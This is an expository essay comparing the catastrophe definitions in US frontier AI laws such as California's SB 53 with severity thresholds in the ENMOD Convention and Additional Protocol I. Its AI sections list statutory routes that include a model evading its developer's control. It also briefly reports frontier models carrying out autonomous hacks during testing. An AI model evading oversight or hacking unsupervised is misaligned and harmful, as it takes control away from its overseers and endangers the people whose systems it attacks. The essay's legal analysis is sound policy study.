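# Legal tests of widespread, lasting and severe harm as models for defining non-lethal AI catastrophes

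## What a severity threshold does, and which harms frontier AI laws leave out

A severity threshold is the level of harm above which a legal rule, duty or crime applies. Treaties on war and the environment tend to set it with adjectives such as "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe", whose meanings diplomats, judges and scholars have debated for decades. The first American laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) set it mostly by the number of deaths or serious injuries and the dollar value of property damage. Numbers are easier to apply, but these laws leave out non-lethal catastrophes, which are harms extreme in scale, duration or depth that cause few or no deaths and little property damage. A harm could affect millions of people for years without killing anyone, and none of these laws would count it as a catastrophe. The older adjectives may help define such harms.

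A severity threshold can trigger a duty to plan for a harm or report it, open the way to liability, or mark the point where a crime begins. An organisation can also use one to decide which risks to examine first. The right height depends on the purpose, because the consequences of a mistake differ. Setting a reporting threshold too low gives an agency some unnecessary reports, while the same mistake in a criminal law may send somebody to prison for conduct the legislature never meant to punish. So "severe" can reasonably mean something much graver in an indictment than on an incident form, and anyone who borrows a definition should check what it was originally used for.

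California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets several severity thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", which begins above 50 casualties. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. One bodily injury is enough to qualify if it resulted from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The threshold is lower still in the chapter protecting whistleblowers, where any amount of property damage from stolen or altered weights is enough.

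### The definition and its copies

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A catastrophic risk, for these companies, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying such a model will "materially contribute" to one of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is damage to property, or loss of it, worth more than $1 billion. Either result must come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

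- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property.

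The threshold applies to a risk, so a developer has to use it before anything has gone wrong, on events that may never happen.

California's SB 1047 of 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used the term "critical harm" and would have imposed far more duties than SB 53 does. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed safeguards to prevent critical harms, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk has to assess it, describe its approach to it and follow its own published framework, but the law sets no standard for how good that framework must be.

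New York's RAISE Act also began with "critical harm". According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original threshold was death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and signed a replacement on March 27, 2026; the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops "critical harm" and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its list of ways the harm can come about. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident.

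Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law, and its law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports that description.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from July 2026, has the same casualty, property and single-incident limits (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It widens the first route by adding cyber weapons to the other four kinds (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats plan to investigate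 AI companies and push for new rules after frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing. Those hacks fit the present definition awkwardly. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed routes, but it falls well below the casualty and property thresholds if it hurts nobody and destroys little property.

### How a large harm drops out

Suppose a national government uses a frontier model to check its voter rolls, and officials review the model's decisions in batches before they take effect. Over three elections, the model wrongly removes four million people, but nobody dies and nothing is physically damaged.

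The casualty count is zero. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so a lawyer might argue that the term includes grave psychological harm. That argument could matter for some other AI harms, but losing a vote isn't an injury on any ordinary reading.

The word "property" doesn't help much either. It includes intangible property, and presumably money taken from bank accounts, but not a vote, freedom of movement, or the public's confidence that an election was fair.

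The statute also requires the harm to come from a single incident, but it doesn't define "incident". The model made four million decisions over several years. If one faulty update had removed everybody overnight, that could plausibly count as a single incident, but the same errors spread over three elections probably would not. This limit can also exclude harms that meet the property test. Suppose a model, with nobody supervising it, runs 200,000 frauds that take $10,000 each. The total is $2 billion, and theft by false pretense is one of the routes the statute lists, but whether the law covers the frauds depends on whether a court treats them as one incident or 200,000.

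Finally, the voter-roll case fits none of the routes. The model built no weapon. Officials reviewed its work, so it had some human oversight, though it is debatable how meaningful a batch review is. In any case, removing someone from a roll is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The model did the job its user gave it, so it did not evade anyone's control. If the government were the federal one and the programme were lawful, the exclusion for federal activity would be enough to rule out the case.

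The case fails three separate requirements, on size, a single incident and a listed route, so changing only one of them would not bring it under the law. If a legislature added "or deprives a million people of a basic right" to the casualty and property counts, the law would still exclude this harm because it would still require a single incident and a listed route.

The harm may still be unlawful, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place and election, privacy or discrimination law might well apply. But it falls outside California's duties for catastrophes, which require a developer to look for the danger in advance and tell the public how it does so. An AI law could include such harms. The European Union's AI Act, for example, counts some breaches of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents.

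### Why legislators wanted something they could count

In its findings for SB 53, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A casualty count serves that aim well because an engineer at the company and a lawyer in the Attorney General's office are less likely to disagree about whether 51 people are dead than about whether a harm to democracy is grave.

The routes have a different origin. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report found "growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Those three dangers appear in the findings of SB 53 and, in broader form, in its list of routes. Newsom had stressed in his veto that regulation should be based on empirical evidence, so a bill that stayed close to the report was more likely to be signed. According to the California Senate Rules Committee,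 the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, promoted the bill's "tightly defined" list of reportable incidents as a merit.

Bargaining also shaped the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", added the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The definition is therefore narrow partly on principle and partly because legislators compromised to pass the bill, and it is hard to tell from the documents how much each reason mattered.

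The argument from certainty is strong where a threshold exposes someone to prison or ruinous damages. SB 53 requires paperwork and some testing, and its penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the property loss in the definition. Duties this light could reasonably have a lower or somewhat vaguer threshold. The best reply is that developers must assess every risk inside the definition, so each extra category adds work, and an instruction to assess "all serious harm to society" would probably produce a few pages of boilerplate. That is a good reason to avoid an open-ended phrase, but a weaker reason to reject a new category with clear limits.

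In its passage on whistleblowers, the California Senate Rules Committee analysis describes models running in healthcare, finance, employment, education and government services, and warns that dangerous practices "can affect millions, if not billions, of people". But the new chapter protects employees only if they report a breach of the act or a danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk as defined. An employee who found that a model was rejecting valid benefit claims across a state would normally have to rely on older whistleblower law.

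Most published criticism concerns issues other than the severity threshold. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no way to verify what companies report, no minimum standard for their precautions and no emergency powers. It adds that a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. These criticisms all concern what happens after a risk meets the threshold. The group comes closest to addressing the threshold when it asks that a federal agency be able to change which incidents companies must report. California's yearly review of the act's definitions covers which models and developers fall under the act, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

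### How the criteria join

Most severity thresholds have more than one criterion, and how the criteria are joined can matter as much as the criteria themselves. Suppose a rule has three criteria for harm: severe, widespread and long-lasting. A disjunctive test joins them with "or", so meeting any one is enough. A cumulative test joins them with "and", so a harm must meet all three. A mixed test requires one particular criterion and at least one of the others, as in "severe and either widespread or long-lasting".

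| Severe | Widespread | Long-lasting | Disjunctive | Cumulative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | met | met | met |
| yes | yes | no | met | – | met |
| yes | no | yes | met | – | met |
| yes | no | no | met | – | – |
| no | yes | yes | met | – | – |
| no | yes | no | met | – | – |
| no | no | yes | met | – | – |
| no | no | no | – | – | – |
| **Combinations that pass** | | | **7** | **1** | **3** |

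Some combinations of criteria are much more common than others, so the number of combinations a test covers doesn't show how many events it covers. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful events, each criterion holds for one event in ten, and the three criteria are independent. The disjunctive test would cover 1 − 0.9³ of the events, or 271. The cumulative test would cover 0.1³, or one event. The mixed test would cover 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 19. In reality, severe harms probably tend to spread and to last, which would raise the cumulative figure, but the gap would usually stay large.

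SB 53 mixes "and" and "or" conditions. Leaving aside the exclusions, it requires casualties or property loss (or both), a single incident, and at least one of a weapon, unsupervised crime or escape from control. These six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers, of which 3 × 1 × 7 = 21 pass.

It is easy to misstate how the law's conditions are joined. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy group's explainer, puts the size of the harm and the three routes in a single list joined by "or", and its definition has no single-incident limit. Read literally, it would count 62 of the 64 combinations as catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model breaking into one laptop unsupervised.

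## The ENMOD Convention: area, duration and severity given agreed meanings

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) is a 1976 treaty that bans using the environment as a weapon. Effects meet its severity threshold if they are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", a disjunctive test that requires only one of the three. The negotiators recorded what they meant by each word in an interpretive understanding, which is an agreed statement, kept beside a treaty, of what its terms mean. It gives a rough area for "widespread" and a rough length of time for "long-lasting".

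The treaty has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), report in *ENMOD* that nobody has ever made a formal complaint or brought a case under it. So although the definitions are a good example of drafting, no dispute has tested them.

### From cloud seeding to a treaty

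During the Vietnam War, the United States sprayed millions of litres of herbicide on Vietnamese jungle in Operation Ranch Hand and cleared more jungle with ploughs, according to the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025). A separate programme to make rain in Laos by seeding clouds alarmed the US Senate, according to Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), the fullest recent study of the treaty. The trials achieved very little, but senators feared what a better version might do, and in July 1973 they called for an international ban. Defense Department officials briefed a subcommittee on their weather work in a top-secret session in March 1974, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the transcript two months later in *Weather Modification* (1974).

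In 1974 the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which did not want a complete ban, said that any treaty should cover only effects that were "long-lasting, widespread or severe". Jarose finds that it apparently did so to keep the option of making fog or rain for tactical purposes. The Soviet Union then surprised the Americans by taking a much broader draft to the United Nations. Its list of prohibited acts included burning vegetation and altering rivers. In August 1975 the two governments presented identical drafts that used the American threshold and left out the Soviet examples.

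The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, revised the text during 1976. The UN General Assembly approved it that December by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The convention came into force in 1978.

### What Article I requires

A state breaks Article I only if all of the following are true:

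- it is a State Party, meaning a country that has joined the treaty;
- it uses an environmental modification technique, which Article II defines as one that changes the earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes";
- the use is military or otherwise hostile;
- the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe;
- the technique is the means of "destruction, damage or injury" to another State Party.

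So a harm needs to have only one of the three qualities (widespread, long-lasting or severe), but it must also meet all of the treaty's other conditions. Even a very severe harm can therefore fall outside the treaty.

The word "deliberate" excludes side effects. If artillery fire at an enemy base happens to set off a landslide, the treaty does not apply, however large the landslide. On Jarose's reading, it would apply if the gunners were trying to cause the landslide. The word "hostile" includes acts outside any armed conflict. The American and Soviet delegations also said that the ban covered defensive use, including by a state on its own territory.

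Six delegations wanted the treaty to protect every country, including those that had not joined. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976), the Soviet Union replied that this would protect non-members while leaving them free to use the same weapons against members, so they would have no reason to join.

States also disagreed about whether Article I, which covers techniques "having" the specified effects, should mention expected effects. The Netherlands, Sweden and Japan wanted it to. The American delegation answered that the ban already covered uses that could reasonably have been expected to cause the specified effects. The text doesn't clearly support that answer, and Jarose reads Article I as requiring actual damage.

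### Several hundred square kilometres, or a season

Delegates from Britain, West Germany, Sweden, Japan and Italy wanted to know what the three adjectives meant. The American delegate, Joseph Martin, told them on April 20, 1976. By September the committee had turned his answer, with changes, into its Understanding on Article I.

| Term | Martin's statement, April 1976 | Understanding, September 1976 |
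|---|---|---|
| Widespread | an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres | the same |
| Long-lasting | a period of months, or about a season | the same in substance |
| Severe | very serious disruption of the environment, used to cause very serious damage or injury to people or property | serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, to natural and economic resources, or to other assets |

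The committee kept Martin's figures for area and time almost unchanged but substantially changed the definition of "severe". Martin's version required a very serious disruption of the environment that caused very serious damage. (The official summary of his statement describes the disruption only as "serious".) The committee's version requires either disruption or harm, which need only be "serious or significant". It also replaces "property" with resources and assets, which can include things that no civilian depends on directly. Jarose's examples are a timber forest and an underground mineral deposit, whose loss might hurt a state only financially.

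The agreed meanings give a measure for "widespread" and "long-lasting" but not for "severe". A circle with a radius of ten kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so an effect the size of a large city could count as widespread. "Severe" is defined as "serious or significant", which is no easier to apply. The definition does add a list of the things that can be harmed, which settles some arguments about what kinds of harm count but not about how much harm is required.

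An effect needs to be only one of widespread, long-lasting or severe, so it can qualify by area or duration however mild it is. A mild effect that lasts a season, for example, is "long-lasting". This would produce absurd results if the treaty did not also require destruction, damage or injury.

Martin added that an area could qualify as widespread if its damage was the cumulative result of operations spread over months or years, provided the area suffered that damage at roughly the same time. This is nearly the opposite of the single-incident limit in California's SB 53. The committee did not write Martin's rule into the Understanding, so it has only the weight of one delegate's explanation.

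Several governments would have preferred to delete the threshold. Mexico's delegation argued that if Article I bans hostile techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, it entitles states to use hostile techniques without such effects. That doesn't follow legally, because an act left out of one treaty can still be unlawful under another. But the political worry was fair, since a government accused of a small attack on its neighbour's weather could point to the threshold and say that the drafters had considered such attacks and chosen not to ban them.

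The United States replied that the threshold would prevent friction over trivial issues and unprovable accusations. But Argentina saw no reason to expect more trivial complaints than under the biological weapons treaty, whose drafters had not limited the ban to what they could verify.

In December 1976 a Dutch delegate, van der Zee, told the General Assembly's First Committee that he had looked for hostile acts that the treaty's threshold would still allow. He had found only small ones, such as diverting a creek near a border or making or clearing fog, which was one of the techniques the Pentagon had wanted to keep.

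### Events presumed to be grave enough

For some events, a complaining state would not need to measure the harm. The Understanding on Article II lists earthquakes, tsunamis, "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", and changes in weather or climate patterns, ocean currents, the ozone layer or the ionosphere. The committee agreed that if hostile use of a technique produced any of these, the harm would exceed the threshold, or could reasonably be expected to. Van der Zee said that using a technique to cause a listed event was "always" prohibited, which suggests that the accused state could not defend itself by showing that the effects had been small.

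Suppose a state diverts an ocean current and a neighbour's fishery collapses. Without the presumption, the neighbour would have to show how much of the sea had changed, how long the change had lasted or how serious the loss was. That might take years of data, including data from before the attack. The presumption removes this burden once the neighbour has shown that the current changed. The neighbour must still prove who changed it, that they did so deliberately and with hostile intent, and that the change was the means of harming it. Because the sea and the weather vary so much, these points are probably harder to prove.

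The presumption also works better for some items than for others. Everyone can agree on whether an earthquake occurred, but an "upset in the ecological balance" is much vaguer. Martin described the balance as an equilibrium among species in "numbers and proportions", without saying how far the numbers had to move. "Changes in weather patterns" includes clouds and precipitation, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish to keep tactical rainmaking. One shower presumably doesn't change a pattern, but the Understanding has no rule for how many would. For these items, deciding whether an event belongs on the list still requires deciding how large it must be.

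The list of examples was originally part of Article II. Several delegations feared that readwould take the examples as the limits of the ban, so the committee moved them into the Understanding and added that they were not exhaustive. Sweden had warned that the examples made the treaty's threshold look higher than it was, and commentators later misread the threshold in much the same way.

### How binding the Understandings are

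The Understandings are not in the treaty, as the ICRC's legal factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* notes. UNODA calls them "an integral part" of the convention but says in the next sentence that they are "not incorporated" into it.

The legal status of the Understandings depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. If the parties accepted the Understandings as an instrument related to the treaty, an interpreter must consider them from the start as part of its context. If they are only preparatory work, an interpreter may use them to confirm a reading, or to choose one where the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Jarose favours the stronger status because states have relied on the Understandings so often. Italy's delegate said at a review conference in 1984 that they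 had "virtually become an integral part of the convention". For these three adjectives, the choice may matter less than it seems, because "widespread" is ambiguous on almost any view and an interpreter would probably use the Understanding in either case.

Argentina's position complicates the claim that all the negotiators agreed. In 1976 its delegation let the committee send the draft to the General Assembly, but recorded that it could not accept the text because it objected to Articles I and II "and their understandings". Brazil also had a reservation about the Understanding on Article I. But when Argentina joined the treaty in March 1987, its declaration, recorded in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987), adopted the agreed definitions. Perhaps it had concluded that if the threshold would remain, a low, defined one was better than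 an undefined one. This change strengthens Jarose's case, because even a former opponent came to read the text through the Understandings.

Keeping definitions outside a treaty lets negotiators agree on a rough figure without putting "approximately a season" in an operative article, and it keeps the treaty's wording short and readable. But it also leaves doubt about the definitions' legal force. West Germany would have preferred to put the explanations in the convention itself, and called the one on Article I an "authentic interpretation".

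The Understanding on Article I ends by stating that its meanings are "intended exclusively for this Convention" and should not affect the same or similar words in other agreements. The immediate reason for this caution was that another conference in Geneva was then negotiating Additional Protocol I, on the conduct of war, which joins very similar adjectives with "and" and sets a far higher threshold. The American delegation said that different wording was appropriate because ENMOD was meant to stop people using the environment as a weapon, while the Protocol was meant to protect the environment from weapons of any kind.

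The clause prevents a lawyer from applying "several hundred square kilometres" to another treaty merely because the word "widespread" appears there. Later drafters can still choose the same meaning, and an expert panel on ecocide reused some of the ENMOD wording in 2021. Uruguay's 2006 war crimes law copies the three adjectives, as Murphy and Obregón Gieseken note. If someone were prosecuted under that law, the court would have to decide whether the agreed meanings also applied, and the defendant could argue that figures meant for disputes between states are too loose for a criminal trial.

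### Why nobody has complained

The treaty's parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than the required ten said yes. But several armed forces include the ban in their manuals, and Australia's 2024 guide to reviewing new weapons has an ENMOD check, so the treaty may influence military lawyers in ways that a record of complaints would not show.

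The 1992 conference followed the Gulf War, in which Iraq had set fire to oil wells and polluted the sea. Argentina called this a clear-cut example of what ENMOD prohibits, but Iraq was not a party. The delegates considered whether the treaty covered such simple methods at all. They agreed that hostile use of herbicides is prohibited if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes effects above the threshold, but they could not agree on other simple methods. They based the herbicide agreement on Martin's 1976 reply to a British question, in which he said that such an upset would be "at a minimum, a widespread effect". Because they used the list, they did not need to discuss square kilometres.

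Many scholars have regarded ENMOD as a "toothless tiger", a ban on artificial earthquakes and hurricanes that no army can make. Part of this reputation comes from scholars repeating one another. Jarose traces a 1982 criticism by the Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat to a 1989 book, which a 1993 article cited, and a 2004 article then cited the 1993 one. Jarose thinks these critics mistook a list of effects that would certainly violate the treaty for the definition of an environmental modification technique. During the negotiations, delegates had discussed burning forests, diverting rivers and polluting the sea, and Martin's main concern was to separate intended environmental change from accidental damage. On this reading, any method, however simple, qualifies if its user intends to change the environment.

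Some of the drafting history counts against Jarose's reading. The identical drafts dropped the Soviet examples of fire and rivers, and several delegations asked for more realistic examples without getting them. Jarose answers that the list included only events that would always cross the threshold, which makes sense, since a forest fire may be large or small. Herbicides are the strongest support for Jarose's reading. Spraying plants requires no exotic science, and nothing in the text makes it a special exception, as Canada's delegate pointed out in 1992. Jarose's reading fits the words better, but the parties have not adopted it and it remains contested.

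The severity test seems to have had little to do with the treaty's lack of use. In the Gulf War, the fact that Iraq was not a party was enough to rule the treaty out. The treaty has 78 parties, compared with 193 members of the United Nations, so both countries are parties in only about 16% of possible pairs. That figure understates the treaty's reach, because most major military powers are parties.

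The flood caused by the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023 is a cleaner comparison because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Convention. Jarose puts the affected area at 7,300 square kilometres, many times the figure in the Understanding. But a complainant would still have to show that Russia destroyed the dam intentionally, and that releasing a reservoir is a "manipulation of natural processes". It would then have to take the complaint to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Sweden and the Netherlands objected to that procedure in 1976.

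Still, the threshold may have done some indirect damage, because the list written to make it easier to apply led people to think that the treaty covered only disasters. A simpler explanation for the lack of complaints is that no state has developed working weather weapons. The threshold could well be decisive for a small attack. The rainmaking trials in Laos would probably have met none of the three criteria, because their results were negligible.

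## Additional Protocol I: why a test with all three criteria has almost never been met

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that adds rules on war between states to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It bans ways of fighting that would cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". ENMOD uses almost the same adjectives, but the Protocol joins them with "and", so damage must meet all three criteria. Damage that covered half a country and poisoned its water would still fall below the threshold if it did not last long enough.

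Official bodies compared the damage from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia with this threshold, and both times they found that it fell short. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has been able to prosecute a related war crime since 2002. According to the Environmental Law Institute, an American research group, it has never charged anyone with that crime, probably because the threshold is so high.

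### The ban and the war crime

Article 35(3) bans any weapon or tactic that an army uses in order to harm the environment this badly, or that "may be expected" to do so, and the harm must meet all three criteria. It therefore covers expected side effects, which ENMOD leaves out. Because expected damage is enough, an army can break the rule before any damage has been measured.

Article 55(1) requires armies to take care to protect the environment against the same degree of damage, and refers to harm that would "prejudice the health or survival of the population". According to the ICRC's 2020 *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict*, it overlaps with Article 35(3) because some delegates wanted to protect nature for its own sake and others only where people depend on it, and the conference adopted an article for each view. An attack that ruins an uninhabited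 desert can still break Article 35(3). Article 55(2) bans attacks on the environment as reprisals.

Under most of the law on incidental damage in war, an army may damage a forest while attacking a military target if the damage isn't excessive compared with the military advantage it expects to gain. Damage above the Protocol's threshold makes the attack unlawful however important the target. The ICRC, borrowing a phrase from a US Army handbook, calls this an "absolute ceiling of permissible destruction" and says that is why the threshold is high. Damage below the ceiling is still unlawful if it is excessive compared with the expected advantage.

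The United States never ratified the Protocol. It also rejects the ICRC's view that the ban has become customary law, which would bind countries outside the treaty. In the American view, even damage on this scale is unlawful only if it is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage (Biggerstaff and Schmitt, 2023, *Protecting the environment in armed conflict*).

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, also has such a balance. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime to launch certain attacks in a conflict between states. Where the charge is environmental damage, the prosecutor must prove that the accused:

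- launched the attack intentionally;
- knew that it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment;
- knew that this damage would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated.

If an air force bombs a chemical depot knowing that this will poison 1,000 square kilometres of inhabited wetland for thirty years, it breaks the Protocol regardless of the depot's military value. To convict the officer who ordered the attack, a prosecutor would also have to show that this value was plainly too small to justify the poisoning, and that the officer knew it.

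The last point is especially awkward because of a footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the document that sets out what prosecutors must prove. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, points out that the footnote requires the accused to have made a "value judgement" about whether the damage would be excessive, using the information available at the time. Lawyers disagree about whether a court should ask what the accused concluded or whether that conclusion was reasonable. If only the accused's own conclusion matters, someone who never weighed the damage might escape conviction, though Truth Hounds finds some agreement that the law should not excuse such recklessness.

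The crime is easier to prove than it looks in one respect. Truth Hounds points out that the attack need not cause any damage, because the offence lies in launching it with the required knowledge. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to wait thirty years to see whether a wetland recovers, but must still prove that the officer foresaw damage lasting that long.

### From a season to thirty years

Neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute defines the three adjectives. The ICRC reviewed the records of the 1974–1977 drafting conference and then proposed its own readings.

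| Term | Drafting record | ICRC reading, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | the "scope or area affected", with no figure | several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-term | "perhaps for ten years or more" in one working group; at least 20 or 30 years for some delegates | more than a season, and probably years (possibly 10 to 30) |
| Severe | the harm that the damage does to the civilian population | large-scale damage to an ecosystem, or to people's health or survival |

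Sources disagree about whether the drafters set a figure for "widespread". Biggerstaff and Schmitt write that the Protocol "uses the same standards" as ENMOD, which would mean several hundred square kilometres. The ICRC found no figure in the records and reports that several delegations said the terms had different meanings in the two treaties. The ICRC's account is better supported. Schmitt himself wrote in 1997, in an article that the ICRC quotes, that the drafting process gave "no indication" of what the word meant.

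The ICRC nevertheless adopts the ENMOD figure, arguing that it is the only legal definition and that any other number would be arbitrary. This is sensible, but the delegates seem to have had something much larger in mind. Some spoke of "the destruction of entire regions", and one example was the spraying of herbicides over about 25,000 square kilometres of South Vietnam.

"Long-term" is harder to define. The working group that suggested ten years didn't specify a period, because it said nobody could be certain how long the period might be. Delegates did agree to exclude short-term damage of the kind artillery causes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) later recommended starting from ENMOD's definition of about a season, but the ICRC considers that too short for damage to whole ecosystems. An army therefore can't tell from these sources whether the ban covers an attack that would ruin a river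 for five years.

In discussing what "severe" should mean, delegates rejected a proposal to ban anything that disturbed the stability of an ecosystem, because a small disturbance could do that. Britain's delegation gave the example of flattening a clump of trees. At the other extreme, North Vietnam and Mongolia spoke of the deaths of two or three million people. The record also describes the harm as likely to threaten the population's survival "over a long term", so a court might count duration twice, under both "long-term" and "severe".

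The ICRC's reading makes the test easier to meet in two ways. First, it counts damage cumulatively, so several polluted areas can together be widespread, and it cites an analysis that treated the separate oil spills of the 1991 Gulf War as a single operation. Second, it says that armies must use current scientific knowledge, including knowledge of indirect effects. Using a weapon that seemed acceptable in 1980 could break the rule today if scientists have since learned that its residues last for decades.

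Some armies have changed the test in their manuals. The ICRC found that several manuals, including those of South Africa, Switzerland and Ukraine, mention only one or two of the criteria or join them with "or". Germany's 2013 manual replaces the three criteria with a single standard, damage that "significantly exceeds normal combat damage".

### Kuwait's oil in 1991

Before withdrawing from Kuwait in 1991, Iraqi forces burned or damaged almost 600 oil wells. They also spilled 7 to 9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf, according to Biggerstaff and Schmitt. Protocol I did not apply to that war, but lawyers have since used the case to work out what the Protocol's test would require.

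The fires deposited soot over roughly 8,000 square kilometres, many times the ENMOD figure. That is about 45% of Kuwait's area of about 17,800 square kilometres, though the ICRC describes it as more than half the country. Britain's 2004 military manual concludes that the damage would probably have been widespread and severe.

The manual does not add that the damage would have been long-term, and whether it was depends on which effect is measured. Smoke clears once firefighters put out the wells, but oil in soil and sediment can remain much longer. Under the strictest reading, a lawyer in 1991 would have had to predict the condition of the Gulf in 2011 or 2021. The test would have been far easier to meet if "long-term" meant years rather than decades. The committee that later reviewed NATO's bombing noted that experts still disagreed about whether the Gulf War damage had crossed the threshold,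 and thought the difficulty of assessing such damage might partly explain why.

If the manual is right that the damage met the other two criteria, the result depends on duration, but only because the Protocol requires all three. Under ENMOD, which joins the criteria with "or", the area alone would have been enough. The damage would also have passed the test that an expert panel proposed for the crime of ecocide in 2021, which requires damage to be severe and either widespread or long-term.

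The US government did not need to settle the question. Biggerstaff and Schmitt describe how the Department of Defense told Congress that Iraq had broken older rules against destroying property without military need, in the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. The department argued that burning the wells had no military purpose and was "simply punitive destruction". It did not have to estimate how long the damage would last, but it did have to treat the sea and the air as property, which the government was willing to do.

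The UN Security Council also avoided the threshold when Resolution 687 of 1991 made Iraq liable for any direct loss or damage from its unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait, including environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled the claims, awarded billions of dollars for environmental damage. Governments had to show that the invasion had directly caused the harm and that the sums they claimed were reasonable, but not that the harm was widespread, long-term or severe.

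The Commission could use this simpler test because the Security Council had already decided that the invasion was unlawful. The Commission did not have to decide whether setting fire to a particular well also broke the laws of war. Since blame was already settled, requiring a minimum amount of damage would only have left real losses uncompensated.

### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia from March to June 1999, and its targets included chemical plants and oil installations. A committee then advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, dated June 2000, recommended against investigating the environmental damage.

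The committee found the Protocol's conditions "extremely stringent" and their content imprecise. It understood "long-term" to mean years rather than months, so ordinary battlefield damage, such as that done to France in the First World War, would not qualify. It thought even an initial case would be extremely difficult to build. It was also unsure whether the rule applied, since neither the United States nor France had ratified the Protocol at that time.

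The facts were uncertain as well. A UNEP task force had found no environmental catastrophe affecting the Balkans as a whole, but it had found serious pollution that threatened human health at some sites. It said that Pancevo, Kragujevac, Novi Sad and Bor needed immediate action. Some of the contamination clearly predated the war and came from years of poor waste storage, so investigators could not attribute all of it to the bombing. The committee had no independent source to check UNEP's findings against. It also accepted that accurate assessments of the long-term effects might not yet be possible, because the bombing had ended only a year earlier.

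The committee nevertheless concluded that, on the information it had, the damage did not reach the threshold. It would have been safer to say that the damage could not yet be measured. The committee might still have decided not to investigate, but these are different findings, and later readers tend to remember that the damage fell below the threshold.

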